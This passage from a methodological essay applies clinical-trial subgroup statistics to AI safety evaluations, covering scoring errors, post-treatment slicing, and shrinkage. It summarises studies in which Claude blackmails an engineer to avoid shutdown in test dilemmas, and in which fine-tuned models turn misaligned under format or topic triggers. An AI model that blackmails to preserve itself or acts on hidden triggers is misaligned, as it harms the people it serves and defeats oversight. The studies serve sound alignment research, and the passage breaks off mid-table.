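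A new run could settle the question by reversing the user's stated views. The model's answers would then switch if it was following the user, but not if it was guessing. Shuffling the options would reveal any preference for a particular letter. Repeating the runs, as Bellibatlu and colleagues did with the medical agent, would also help, but only with ordinary random sampling. Gringras had the models choose their most likely word wherever the provider allowed it, which can make even an arbitrary choice look stable.

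Even if convergence explains the measured change, the change is real, and someone who puts Opus behind this scaffold will get more sycophantic choices on these questions. But convergence would change the forecast for the next model, because that model's starting score would predict the scaffold's effect better than anything about how it handles social pressure.

### Missing answer options

Map-reduce also changes the question that most of the calls receive. Gringras traced 150 map-reduce runs and found multiple-choice options in 75 of the prompts that asked the model to split the question. The options almost never reached the workers, the calls that answer the sub-questions, appearing in none of 150 prompts to the first worker, 3 of 148 to the second and 5 of 125 to the third. The workers were in effect answering open-ended questions, and the final call had to turn their answers into a letter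 choice.

To measure what the missing options cost, Gringras added them to every worker's prompt, with an instruction to consider them. Five models answered 100 BBQ and 100 TruthfulQA questions:

| Model | Safe answers of 200, direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
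| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

Without the options, the losses range from 7.5 pp on Llama to 30.5 pp on DeepSeek. With them, they range from 1.5 pp on Opus to 10.5 pp on DeepSeek. Much of the apparent difference between models therefore came from how well each answered without the options. The added instruction may also have helped. The 95% interval for Llama's recovery runs from −6 to +6 pp, so "0%" is only a rough figure. A small test with LangChain, a commercial framework for building agents, supports this interpretation. LangChain's version of map-reduce shows the workers the original question, and it lowered DeepSeek's accuracy on 50 BBQ questions by 4 pp, compared with 28 pp for Gringras's version.

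The experiment that restored the answer options left out the sycophancy questions, so it cannot explain the sycophancy result. In a separate experiment that included them, five models answered 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. They answered each version once through a direct call and once through a scaffold that showed every worker the whole question, for a total of 4,400 answers. The share of safe answers was higher in open-ended form by 4.8 pp on BBQ, 5.7 pp on TruthfulQA and 19.6 pp on sycophancy. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, accuracy was 9.2 pp lower in open-ended form.

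The sycophancy gap between formats also varied widely by model. Opus scored 42.1% in multiple-choice form and 75.0% in open-ended form, while GPT-5.2 scored 57.1% and 60.0% (higher is less sycophantic). GPT-5.2 was the least sycophantic of the five models in multiple-choice form, and Opus was the least sycophantic in open-ended form. A mitigation that only led models to answer in free text could seem to help Opus by 33 pp and GPT-5.2 by 3 pp.

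But this makes Opus's loss under map-reduce harder to explain. Open-ended questions raised its score, so the change of format alone should have produced a gain. Perhaps the loss comes from the final step, where the model sees the user's opinions and the options again.

The two formats were also scored differently. A program read the multiple-choice letters, and a language model judged the open-ended answers, so the gaps of roughly 5 to 20 percentage points combine a change in the answers with a change in the scoring. People could separate these effects by labelling a sample of answers from both formats without seeing the scores.

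### Errors in the scoring

Imagine a scorer that catches a share s of the real violations and wrongly flags a share f of the safe answers. The violation rate it reports is

measured rate = f + (s − f) × true rate

If the true rate of an outcome is p, a scorer with true-positive rate s and false-positive rate f reports a rate of f + (s − f)p on average. When s and f are the same in both arms, subtracting one arm from the other cancels the first f and leaves (s − f) times the true effect. This measured effect is smaller than the true effect but has the same sign, as long as the scorer is better than chance. If the mitigation changes s or f, the measured rates can differ between arms even when the true effect is zero.

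Suppose the review step cuts true violations from 20% to 15% on both of the company's models, and the scorer catches every violation but also flags 2% of safe answers. On model A, the measured rate falls from 21.6% to 16.7%. On model B, the review step also makes the answers longer, and the scorer then flags 10% of the safe ones, so the measured rate rises from 21.6% to 23.5%. Because of the scorer's errors, the review step appears to help model A and harm model B, even though it reduces true violations equally on both.

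An earlier version of Gringras's study had a similar problem because it used keywords to detect refusals. The classifier tended to mistake wordy reasoning for partial compliance, and some scaffolds make answers wordier. When a language-model judge later rescored the same answers, a 14.2 pp fall in one measure for DeepSeek on borderline requests became a 3.6 pp rise. A 28.6 pp fall in a measure of agreement disappeared, and the share of sub-calls that seemed to leak information dropped from 39.3% to 4.4%. The keyword classifier would have created, reversed or overstated four of the five exploratory findings. The fifth, a fall in unnecessary refusals under map-reduce, held up at 13.7 pp instead of 15.3 pp.

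Multiple-choice answers are simpler to score, but scoring them can go wrong too. One of Gringras's scoring programs looked for a single capital letter and sometimes mistook the pronoun "I" for an answer. This hurt only the framework whose answers were long, and fixing it shrank the gap between two frameworks from 48 to 15 percentage points. In another case, reading the last answer marker in a response instead of an earlier one raised Llama 4's BBQ accuracy from 76.7% to 93.0% and hardly affected the other models. Both errors could be mistaken for real differences between systems. Gringras found the pronoun error by reading the raw outputs, after a statistical check of many alternative analyses had missed it.

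Language-model judges can also change their verdicts when a safety policy is reworded but its meaning stays the same. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) gave judges records of what agents had done, along with a written safety policy, and then changed only the policy. Three annotators confirmed that some of the rewrites kept the policy's meaning. After subtracting the rate at which a judge contradicts itself on identical prompts, these rewrites still changed up to 9.1% of verdicts. For three of the four main judges, the rewrite that changed the most verdicts moved the policy's exceptions into a section at the top. Depending on the judge, 18 to 43% of the changed verdicts concerned clear cases, where the wording should not have mattered. A larger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no excess changes when the meaning stayed the same.

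The judges did respond to real changes in the policy. Replacing a strict version with a lenient one changed 32 to 71% of verdicts, almost all from unsafe to safe. If an evaluator translates the policy for each language slice and one translation is slightly more lenient, they could therefore mistake the translation's effect for a property of that slice. Using the same wording for both arms of a slice cancels much of the distortion, but a more lenient policy can still shrink the measured effect there.

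The best check is to have humans label a sample from every combination of slice and arm, which gives the scorer's error rates in each. Overall agreement is not enough, because it can be high even when agreement on one slice is much lower. When GPT-5.2 rescored about 200 of Gringras's answers, it agreed with the original scores 90% of the time. But Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.95 on TruthfulQA and 0.49 on the refusal set.

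### Slices that the mitigation creates

Suppose the review step does nothing. The assistant violates the policy on 20% of requests in both arms, and which requests those are varies at random from run to run. An evaluator splits the requests by whether the assistant refused them outright under review, and half were refused. None of the refusals is a violation, but the same requests had a 20% violation rate without review, so review seems to reduce violations by 20 pp in this half. The other half contains all the violations that occurred under review, so its rate is 40%, compared with 20% without review, and review seems to increase violations by 20 pp. The evaluator finds a large and highly significant sign flip even though the review has no effect.

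The fault is sorting requests by something that happened after the mitigation started. Gringras's grouping by sub-question has this fault, because each model wrote its own sub-questions and may have repeated the user's opinions mainly on questions where those opinions were hard to ignore. The same doubt weakens the earlier argument against guessing. Researchers could test the cause directly by deleting the opinions from a random half of the sub-questions.

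Discarding unusable answers creates the same problem on a smaller scale. On the multiple-choice questions, the scoring program could not read 1.0% of Gemini 3 Pro's direct answers and 3.4% of those under ReAct. ReAct lowered the safety score by 1.6 pp if unreadable answers count as unsafe, but raised it by 0.6 pp if the evaluator drops them. Gringras is right to report both figures, because a user who receives an unreadable answer has a problem even if the model's values are unchanged.

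Choosing requests by their result without the mitigation is safer, but only if the evaluator then runs them again without it and uses the new run as the baseline. In the invented test, 20% of requests caused violations in one run, so the violation rate among those requests was 100% in that run. If violations occur at random, the rate for the same requests would fall back to 20% in a second run, even without the mitigation. An evaluator who compared the mitigation with the first run would wrongly credit it with an 80 pp gain. Collections of prompts that broke an unprotected model can produce this error whenever the model's answers vary between runs.

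### Slices that resemble the training data

Some gains that appear in only one subgroup are real but narrower than the subgroup's label suggests. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, such as one where it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. They generated thousands of similar scenarios and trained the model on about 10,000 responses in which the assistant behaved well. Misbehaviour on the test fell from 22% to 15%, and to about 3% when the responses also explained the ethical reasons for the choice.

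Training on the test-like scenarios brought no comparable improvement on a separate automated audit covering many kinds of misbehaviour. The evidence supports only a gain on dilemmas built like the training examples. An evaluator who had made the dilemmas one subgroup of a larger test would have seen a large gain there and little elsewhere, and might have wrongly concluded that the training works for ethical dilemmas in general.

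Kutasov and colleagues also trained the model on conversations in which the user faces the dilemma and asks for advice. This set looked much less like the test and had 3 million tokens, compared with about 85 million in the largest set of test-like scenarios. The model trained on it did about as well on the test and had the best overall result on the audit. A gain that extends to material unlike the training data is much better evidence of a general improvement. To look for such a gain, evaluators need a held-out test whose scenarios differ from the training data in form as well as wording.

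Training data can also determine where a mitigation fails. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code without warning the user, and then misbehave in unrelated conversations. One proposed mitigation, mixing the bad examples with harmless ones, seemed to work on standard test questions. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time even when 90% of its training examples were insecure code. But when the researchers asked for answers formatted as a Python string, as in a coding task, a model trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time.

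The trigger can be a topic instead of a format. One version of GPT-4o was trained on recipes, a fifth of which involved fish and contained poison. It gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip. Dubiński and colleagues found that the mitigations often lowered the rate of misaligned answers in these contexts as well, so they still had value. For instance, after further training on 10,000 harmless conversations, a model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time with the Python format.

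Another mitigation adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour seem expected. GPT-4.1 had learned to answer as Hitler whenever a question used a particular format, and when asked its name, it gave Hitler's in 31% of answers. When training included the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", most versions of the model almost never gave that name in ordinary use. But when the same instruction appeared in the test prompt, nearly 100% of answers gave it. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought the name back in a substantial share of answers. With a different training instruction, a much narrower range of prompts triggered the behaviour, so the size of the problem is hard to predict.

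Before running the test, evaluators who know what went into the training can write some requests that resemble the mitigation's examples, some that resemble the data that caused the original fault, and some that resemble neither. They can then report the effect on each group separately.

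## Can a subgroup benefit be believed when the overall result is null?

Suppose the review step's gain on Swahili requests remains significant after a correction for the number of languages, differs significantly from the effect in the other languages, and does not come from a scoring error. The overall effect is still indistinguishable from zero. Medical statisticians disagree about how much that null result should count against the subgroup finding.

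### The overall result as a gate

Some hold that nobody should believe a subgroup benefit unless the trial as a whole succeeded. Ninomiya, Miura and colleagues (2025), in *How to report and discuss subgroup analyses in clinical practice guidelines?*, give a procedure for deciding which subgroup results may enter the Japanese Lung Cancer Society's treatment guidelines. It first requires a meaningful benefit in the main analysis of all randomised patients. It also requires that the subgroup be defined by something known before randomisation, and that an interaction test give a p-value below 0.15. In principle, a result that fails any of these requirements stays out of the guidelines.

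The argument for the gate is that it controls the false-positive rate. A trial allows a 5% chance of a false positive, and its main comparison normally uses all of it. If that comparison fails and the researchers then test subgroups, each test gives a useless drug another chance to appear effective. With the gate, a drug that does nothing for anyone can reach the subgroup tests only through a false positive in the main comparison, so the total chance of a false positive stays at 5%. This is the fixed-order method with the overall result tested first.

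Requiring an overall benefit before testing subgroups offers no such protection once a treatment works on average. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* describes the CAPRIE trial, which compared clopidogrel with aspirin in patients at risk of heart attacks and strokes. Clopidogrel cut these events by 8.7% overall (p = 0.043). The reduction was 23.8% in patients with diseased leg arteries and 7.3% in those who had had a heart attack, while patients who had had a stroke did 3.7% worse (interaction p = 0.042). The authority for England and Wales accepted a benefit for all patients, but the German authority accepted it only for those with diseased leg arteries.

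### When the average describes nobody

The opposing view is that a null average cannot rule out a real benefit, because an average over opposite effects doesn't describe any of the subgroups. In the first section's cancellation example, where the review step helps model A as much as it harms model B, the overall test is significant only 5% of the time, so the gate rejects the real benefit to model A the other 95%. The gate would also have discarded Gringras's finding that map-reduce moved Llama 4 and Opus 4.6 in opposite directions on sycophancy.

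Bath, Howard and Hacke (2025), in *The hazards of chasing subgroups in neutral stroke trials*, describe both positions and add, in favour of looking at subgroups, that the false-positive rate of an interaction test hardly depends on the overall effect. If two equally large and equally noisy subgroups have estimated effects d₁ and d₂, the average effect is (d₁ + d₂)/2 and the interaction is d₁ − d₂. Noise in d₁ moves the average and the interaction in the same direction, while noise in d₂ moves them in opposite directions by the same amounts, so the two are uncorrelated. A null average is therefore no evidence about whether the interaction is due to chance.

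If a mitigation's average effect is exactly zero, a benefit in one subgroup requires an offsetting harm elsewhere. Roes and Wittes (2023) give a medical example in *14th Annual University of Pennsylvania Conference on statistical issues in clinical trials*. In a trial of the antibody oregovomab for ovarian cancer, 79% of high-risk patients on the drug were free of disease at six months, compared with 39% on placebo (p = 0.04). The drug had no effect overall, and low-risk patients did worse on it. Wittes thought that anyone who believed in the benefit also had to accept equally strong evidence of harm, and that the simpler explanation for both was that the drug had no effect. The investigators then ran a larger trial in high-risk patients and found no difference.

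This objection is strong only for large subgroups. If the overall effect is zero, a benefit in half the test requires an equal loss in the other half. Swahili requests are a tenth of the test, so a 10 pp gain on them requires an average loss of only 1.1 pp elsewhere, and a mitigation could easily have a side effect of that size.

Another complaint about the gate, a practical one, is that it turns a matter of degree into a yes or no. MDedge's *Trials offer lessons despite negative primary endpoints* quotes the trialists Stuart Pocock and Gregg Stone, who call it "overly simplistic" to label every trial positive or negative at p = 0.05. According to Roes, who works with the European Medicines Agency, European regulators may still consider a subgroup after a failed trial if the medical need is urgent and the evidence in that subgroup is compelling, though he calls this the most complicated case.

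### How many false positives a failed trial adds

*Level of evidence for promising subgroup findings in a negative trial* (Tanniou, van der Tweel and Roes, 2013) simulated drug trials to see how often researchers would credit a useless drug with a benefit if they could turn to a subgroup after a null overall result. The false-positive rate rose substantially, most of all when the subgroup was small. A subgroup p-value below 0.001 made the evidence stronger, but such a result is unlikely when the overall result is not significant. The full study, *Level of evidence for promising subgroup findings in an overall non-significant trial* (Tanniou, van der Tweel and colleagues, 2016), found that the false-positive rate rose to as much as double the intended rate.

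A useless drug has a 2.5% chance of showing a benefit in any one test. Also testing a small subgroup nearly doubles the chance of a false benefit, because the subgroup contributes little to the overall result and is therefore almost a separate test. A large subgroup adds less because it shares most of its patients with the overall test. These figures assume one subgroup named in advance. An evaluator who can fall back on any of 12 languages has the 26% chance of finding a false benefit calculated earlier.

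In the simulations, the false-positive rate for the subgroup test reached 23% when the overall one-sided p-value fell between 0.025 and 0.05, which researchers often call a trend. An overall result that narrowly misses significance therefore doesn't make a subgroup benefit more believable. The subgroup's patients are also in the overall comparison, so any luck that brought the overall result close to significance has probably helped the subgroup too.

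In the 2013 simulations, requiring the subgroup result to recur in a new trial brought the error rate very close to its intended value. A useless drug would have to show a false benefit in the same subgroup twice, and the chance of that is about 0.025 × 0.025, or one in 1,600. Even if evaluators first pick the best of 12 slices, a useless mitigation has only about a 0.65% chance (26% × 2.5%) of passing both steps, because the second test covers only the slice they picked. About a quarter of useless mitigations would still trigger an unnecessary second test. Repeating a drug trial is expensive, but an AI evaluator who can write new requests can usually repeat a test with modest effort.

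*Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* advises researchers to make the second test large enough to detect the effect the first trial was designed to detect, because the observed subgroup effect is probably larger than the true one. If evaluators took the 10 pp Swahili gain at face value, they would use about 200 new requests per arm. If the true gain were 5 pp, a test of that size would detect it only about a quarter of the time, and they would need about 900 per arm for an 80% chance.

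### Clomethiazole and amlodipine

The CLASS trial tested the sedative clomethiazole in 1,353 people who had just had a stroke. After 90 days, 56.1% of those on the drug and 54.8% of those on placebo could manage most daily activities (p = 0.649). Among the 545 patients with the most severe type of stroke, the figures were 40.8% on the drug and 29.8% on placebo (p = 0.008). Among the rest, the figures were 67.3% and 70.3% (p = 0.358). The interaction between treatment and stroke type had a p-value of 0.038.

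Doctors had classified the strokes before randomisation, so treatment could not have affected who was in which subgroup. But Bath and colleagues count this comparison as unplanned. The investigators had planned to compare patients by their score on a stroke severity scale, and the interaction between treatment and that score was also significant (p = 0.030). They then chose patients for the next trial by stroke type rather than by the planned scale.

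That trial was *Clomethiazole Acute Stroke Study in ischemic stroke (CLASS-I)* (2002), with 1,198 patients, 96% of whom had the severe type. This time 42% of patients on clomethiazole and 46% on placebo reached the same level of independence (p = 0.11). The published percentages give a 95% interval for the effect of about −10 to +2 pp, which excludes the 11 pp gain seen in CLASS. Half of the patients on the drug became drowsy, as expected, so too low a dose probably doesn't explain the lack of benefit.

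Amlodipine is a harder case, and it suggests that good planning may not be enough to make a subgroup benefit believable. The PRAISE trial gave this blood-pressure drug or a placebo to 1,153 patients with severe heart failure. Death or hospitalisation for a major cardiovascular event occurred in 39% of patients on amlodipine and 42% on placebo (p = 0.31). The investigators had randomised patients with and without coronary artery disease separately, to keep the arms balanced within each group. The drug made no difference in patients with coronary disease, but in those without it, the drug reduced the risk of this combined outcome by 31% (p = 0.04) and the risk of death by 46% (p < 0.001).

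This subgroup was planned and balanced, and its result for deaths met even the strict significance threshold of 0.001. PRAISE-2 then tested amlodipine in 1,654 patients without coronary disease. *Effect of amlodipine on the survival of patients* (2013) reports 278 deaths on the drug and 262 on placebo. The hazard ratio, which is the death rate at any given time on the drug divided by the rate on placebo, was 1.09 (95% interval 0.92 to 1.29). Pooling these patients with the matching subgroup from PRAISE gave a hazard ratio of 0.97.

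Judging by the intervals, the PRAISE subgroup provided only about a fifth as much information as PRAISE-2, and the two estimates are more than three standard errors apart. That is a large gap for two trials of the same drug in the same kind of patient. Selection probably explains some of it. Nobody would have run PRAISE-2 after an unremarkable result, and the striking figure in PRAISE was for deaths, while the evidence on its main outcome was much weaker.

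### Gefitinib and the tumour mutation

Gefitinib blocks EGFR, a receptor that helps tumour cells grow. The ISEL trial compared the drug with a placebo in 1,692 people whose lung cancer had resisted earlier chemotherapy. *Gefitinib plus best supportive care in previously treated patients* (2005) reports a hazard ratio for death of 0.89, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.087). The result was also not significant in patients with adenocarcinoma, a common type of lung cancer, whom the investigators had named as a second main population (0.84, p = 0.089). Survival was longer with gefitinib in two other planned subgroups: people who had never smoked (0.67, p = 0.012) and patients of Asian origin (0.66, p = 0.01).

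Earlier evidence had pointed to these subgroups. Two trials had found that tumours shrank more often in women, in people who had never smoked and in patients with adenocarcinoma, and one of them had found the same in Japanese patients. Other researchers then found that tumours with certain EGFR mutations responded strongly to drugs of this kind, and that these mutations were relatively common in the groups that had done well.

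IPASS, the trial reported by Mok, Wu and colleagues (2009), in *Gefitinib or Carboplatin–Paclitaxel in Pulmonary Adenocarcinoma*, recruited 1,217 previously untreated patients in East Asia with adenocarcinoma who had never smoked or had smoked only lightly and long ago. It compared gefitinib with chemotherapy. The main outcome was the time until the cancer grew or the patient died, and the hazard ratio was 0.74 in favour of gefitinib. The investigators had planned to analyse the mutation as an exploratory question, and got a usable result for 437 patients:

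| EGFR mutation | Patients | Hazard ratio with gefitinib (95% interval) | Tumour shrank, gefitinib | Tumour shrank, chemotherapy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 261 | 0.48 (0.36 to 0.64) | 71.2% | 47.3% |
| Absent | 176 | 2.85 (2.05 to 3.98) | 1.1% | 23.5% |

The interaction was significant at p < 0.001. Judging by the intervals, the effects are in opposite directions and each is at least five standard errors from no effect, so the interaction would easily pass the Gail-Simon test for a sign flip. CancerNetwork reports that NEJ002, a trial restricted to patients with the mutation, gave a hazard ratio of 0.357.

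The median time until tumor growth or death would have hidden all this in IPASS, because it was 5.7 months on gefitinib and 5.8 months on chemotherapy. Chemotherapy did better for about the first six months and gefitinib did better afterwards. After a year, 24.9% of the gefitinib patients and 6.7% of the chemotherapy patients were alive without further tumor growth.

IPASS passed the gate partly because it recruited patients in whom the mutation was common. About 60% of the tested tumours had it. In a population where the mutation is rare, the same comparison should favour chemotherapy, and at some mix in between the overall result would be null. The gate rule would then exclude the finding about the mutation, even though the drug's effect on each type of tumour would be unchanged. This seems the best argument against using the gate to decide whether a subgroup finding is true.

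The reversal also depends on what gefitinib was compared with. Patients without the mutation did worse on gefitinib largely because they missed out on chemotherapy, which worked for some of them. In a placebo comparison such as ISEL, a drug that did nothing for these patients would only reduce the average benefit. The same shift can occur when an evaluator changes the baseline from no safeguard to an existing filter. A new mitigation that has no effect in some subgroup becomes harmful there if it replaces a filter that worked.

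Finally, the reversal concerns tumour growth. In a later analysis of deaths, the hazard ratios were 1.00 with the mutation and 1.18 without it, and the interaction was not significant (p = 0.48). Most patients with the mutation who began with chemotherapy later received a drug like gefitinib, which probably made their survival similar to that of patients who began with gefitinib.

### How often later trials confirm a subgroup

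Three cases chosen because they are famous cannot show how often subgroup claims turn out to be right. *Evaluation of Evidence of Statistical Support and Corroboration of Subgroup Claims in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Wallach, Sullivan and colleagues, 2017) reviewed such claims more systematically and found 117 in the abstracts of 64 trials. Only 46 were supported by a significant interaction test. Other researchers later tried to confirm five of those 46, and none were confirmed.

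That is discouraging, but five attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. Zero successes out of five is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true rate of up to 45%. The claims also came from trials in general, not only from those with a null overall result. The evidence is stronger that researchers rarely check subgroup claims.

Bath and colleagues describe five stroke treatments, including clomethiazole, for which researchers followed up a subgroup from a null trial with a second trial. None of the second trials was positive. Bath and colleagues did not search systematically for these examples, but they know of no stroke treatment for which this approach succeeded. In the first trial of piracetam, another of the five, the investigators had planned to compare patients treated before and after six hours. The drug showed no benefit before six hours, so they moved the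 cutoff to seven, where the benefit was still not significant. The second trial stopped early for futility, and its results remain unpublished.

Two of the others had stronger support. Nitroglycerin patches seemed to help patients treated within six hours. This subgroup was planned in advance, and animal studies and a small ambulance trial also suggested a benefit. But it was one of 15 subgroups, and the larger ambulance trial found no benefit. Nerinetide seemed to help only patients who had not received the clot-dissolving drug alteplase (59.3% had a good outcome, compared with 49.8% on placebo). Blood samples suggested a mechanism, because nerinetide levels were lower in patients who had received alteplase. The next trial, in patients without alteplase, did not confirm the benefit.

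The fifth pair is less clearly a failure. In the first trial, surgery for bleeding in the brain seemed to help when the blood lay near the surface, with an odds ratio for a poor outcome of 0.69 (95% interval 0.47 to 1.01). The second trial was smaller and its result was not significant, but the two trials are consistent, and their combined estimate for such patients is 0.78 (0.61 to 1.00). A later trial of a less invasive operation also suggested a benefit for bleeding near the surface. A modest real effect is still possible, and counting this pair as a refutation would repeat the mistake of reading a non-significant result as no effect.

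### What was different about gefitinib

The p-values could not have told anyone which subgroup to believe:

| First trial | Overall p | Subgroup | Effect in subgroup | Subgroup p | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLASS | 0.649 | Most severe strokes | 11 pp more independent | 0.008 | 4 pp fewer independent |
| PRAISE | 0.31 | No coronary disease | 46% lower risk of death | < 0.001 | 9% higher, not significant |
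| ISEL | 0.087 | Never smoked | 33% lower risk of death | 0.012 | Traced to a mutation and confirmed in patients who had it |

ISEL had the weakest subgroup result of the three. Its confidence intervals imply an interaction p-value of about 0.05 for smoking, no stronger than the 0.038 in CLASS. Its overall two-sided p-value of 0.087 (about 0.04 one-sided) was also in the range where Tanniou and colleagues found false positives most common.

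One difference was that two earlier trials had already pointed to the same kinds of patient, although nitroglycerin also had earlier evidence. Another was a biological explanation, but nerinetide had one too, and such explanations have a poor record. The statistician Lisa McShane told Roes and Wittes's panel that perhaps 20% or fewer of the early trials that match a cancer drug to a tumour's genetic changes have succeeded, even though the biology seemed strong.

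Researchers could also directly measure the cause of gefitinib's benefit. Never having smoked was only a rough sign that a tumour might carry the mutation. When researchers sorted patients by the mutation itself, they found a large benefit in patients who had it and a large disadvantage in those who did not, where the rough sorting had shown only a modest benefit in one group. Sorting by the true cause should increase the contrast, because the rough subgroup mixes patients who have the cause with patients who do not, whereas a chance finding should shrink or disappear. The mutation also explained why the other patients did not respond, but nobody has explained why clomethiazole would help after severe strokes and not after milder ones.

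AI evaluators can use the same check. Suppose the review step seems to help in Swahili, and the proposed explanation is that the assistant often misreads the written policy in that language. The evaluators can do a separate run without review, record the requests in any language where the assistant misreads the policy, and then test the review step on those requests. If the explanation is right, the gain should be larger on those requests than in Swahili as a whole, and it should appear in other languages too. If the gain stays the same size or vanishes, they should doubt the explanation, and probably the Swahili result.

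### Reserving part of the error allowance

Researchers who suspect a subgroup effect before the trial can use a fallback design, in which they split the 5% false-positive allowance in advance, for instance 4% for the overall test and 1% for one named subgroup. If the overall test fails at 4%, they can still claim a benefit in the subgroup when its p-value is below 0.01. If the treatment does nothing for anyone, the total chance of a false positive is at most 5%. The actual chance is a little lower because the subgroup's patients are in both tests, and some versions of the design use that overlap to relax the thresholds slightly.

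Lowering the overall test's threshold from 5% to 4% reduces its chance of detecting an effect only slightly, from 80% to about 77%. With 100 Swahili requests per arm, the subgroup test would detect a true gain of 10 percentage points at the 1% threshold only 28% of the time. The evaluators would need about 290 requests per arm to detect it 80% of the time.

The fallback design never tests the patients outside the named subgroup, so a significant overall result could come entirely from that subgroup. The marker sequential test design addresses this. Evaluators using it would test Swahili first, say at 4%. If Swahili passed, they would test all the other languages together at the full 5%. If it failed, they would test the whole set at the remaining 1%. This suits a safety mitigation that is likely to run on every request, because a gain in Swahili is followed by a separate estimate for the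 other languages. When earlier evidence for a subgroup is strong, researchers can recruit only that subgroup, as NEJ002 did, but then they learn nothing about the others.

Splitting the allowance limits how often researchers are wrong over many trials, but it offers much less assurance about any single trial. If all three first trials had reserved 1% for the subgroups in the table, the CLASS and PRAISE results would have counted as confirmed, and the ISEL result for people who had never smoked would have narrowly missed. It is also hard to name the right subgroup in advance. The ISEL investigators singled out patients with adenocarcinoma, not people who had never smoked.

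## How far should a subgroup estimate be pulled toward the average?

Even a real subgroup gain is usually smaller than the first test suggests, because evaluators notice subgroups whose results stand out, and that is partly luck. Statisticians correct for this with shrinkage, which moves each subgroup's estimate toward the average of all the subgroups. How far an estimate should move depends on how noisy it is and how much the mitigation's true effect varies between subgroups.

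### Why the best slice looks better than it is

Suppose the review step's true effects in 12 slices vary around zero with a standard deviation of 3 pp, and each estimate has a standard error of 6 pp. On average, the best of the 12 estimates will be about 11 pp, but the true effect in that slice will be only about 2 pp. The best estimate tends to reflect both a good true effect and good luck. The variance (the standard deviation squared) is 36 for the noise and 9 for the true effects, so on average about four fifths of the best estimate is luck.

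A significance test does not remove the exaggeration, because a noisy estimate has to be large to pass. In 2014, the statisticians Andrew Gelman and John Carlin proposed that researchers calculate two kinds of error in significant results. A type M (magnitude) error is the factor by which significant estimates exaggerate the true effect on average. A type S (sign) error is a significant estimate that has the wrong sign.

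If the assistant violates the policy on 22 of 40 requests without review and 16 of 40 with it, the measured gain in that subgroup is 15 percentage points (pp), with a standard error of 11 pp. If the true gain is 3 pp, a test of this size will give a significant result only about 6% of the time. Those significant estimates will average about 26 pp in absolute size, almost nine times the true gain, and about one in five will wrongly suggest that review increases violations.

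Statistically significant estimates are less exaggerated in larger tests. In the first section's dilution example, a true gain of 10 pp in Swahili had about an even chance of reaching significance. When it did, the estimate would average about 14 pp, which is about 40% too large. In a test with an 80% chance of detecting the true effect, significant estimates average only about 12% too large.

### The shrinkage formula

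The standard approach is a hierarchical model, which has two layers. The true slice effects vary around a mean m with standard deviation t, and the evaluators measure each of them with a standard error s. If both kinds of variation follow a bell curve, the best estimate of a slice's true effect is

m + t²/(t² + s²) × (measured effect − m)

The fraction is the share of the measured effect's distance from the mean that the adjusted estimate keeps. It comes from averaging the measured effect, weighted by 1/s², with the mean, weighted by 1/t², so the more precise of the two counts for more. When s equals t, the estimate keeps half the distance.

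Suppose the mean effect across slices, m, is zero and the standard deviation of the true effects, t, is 3 pp. In the slice with 40 requests per arm, the standard error is 11 pp, so the estimate keeps 9/(9 + 121), or 7%, of its distance from the mean. The estimated gain shrinks from 15 pp to about 1 pp, with a 95% interval from −4.6 to +6.7 pp. The test still raised the probability that review helps in this slice from 50% to 64%, but the evaluators would need about 540 requests per arm for the estimate to keep half its distance from the mean.

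Evaluators can estimate t from the test, because the variance of the measured effects is on average t² plus the noise variance. In Gringras's main study, the critic's effects on the six models have a variance of about 8.6. Noise accounts for about 1.4 of that, so t is about 2.7 pp. For sycophancy under map-reduce, the variance across five models is about 166 and noise accounts for 9, so t is about 12.5 pp.

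| Estimate | Measured (pp) | s | t | Share kept | After shrinkage (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review step, 40 requests per arm | +15.0 | 11 | 3 | 7% | +1.0 |
| Critic, Llama 4, all benchmarks | +3.8 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 81% | +2.9 |
| Map-reduce, Llama 4, sycophancy | +18.8 | 2.5 | 12.5 | 96% | +18.1 |
| Map-reduce, Opus 4.6, sycophancy | −16.8 | 3.1 | 12.5 | 94% | −15.8 |

Pulling the two sycophancy estimates toward the average barely changes them, because the effects differ between models by far more than the noise. Five models are too few to estimate t precisely, but even a value of 7 pp, about the lowest that fits the data, would still give effects of about +17 and −14 pp.

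If the model is right, the formula also corrects for having picked the best-looking slice. In the example with 12 slices, it shrinks each estimate to a fifth of its size. The largest estimate therefore drops from 11 pp to about 2 pp, which on average matches that slice's true effect.

Shrinkage can also raise a subgroup's estimated benefit. If star signs have no bearing on how aspirin works, t is zero and the estimate for every sign, including Libra and Gemini, becomes the overall benefit of about 2.5 percentage points.

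### Five laboratory tasks

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) uses a hierarchical model to interpret a randomised trial with a null main result. The trial tested AI assistance instead of a mitigation, so a higher success rate with AI is the worrying outcome. For eight weeks in 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together model the making of a virus from a known genetic sequence. One arm could use the internet but not AI, and the other could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

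The main outcome was success in all three core tasks, which were cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four of 77 people with AI achieved this (5.2%), compared with five of 76 without it (6.6%, p = 0.76). The researchers had planned the trial around success rates of 40% and 19%, so it had far too few successes to detect a moderate effect. The table gives the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it:

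| Task | Ratio (95% interval) | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|
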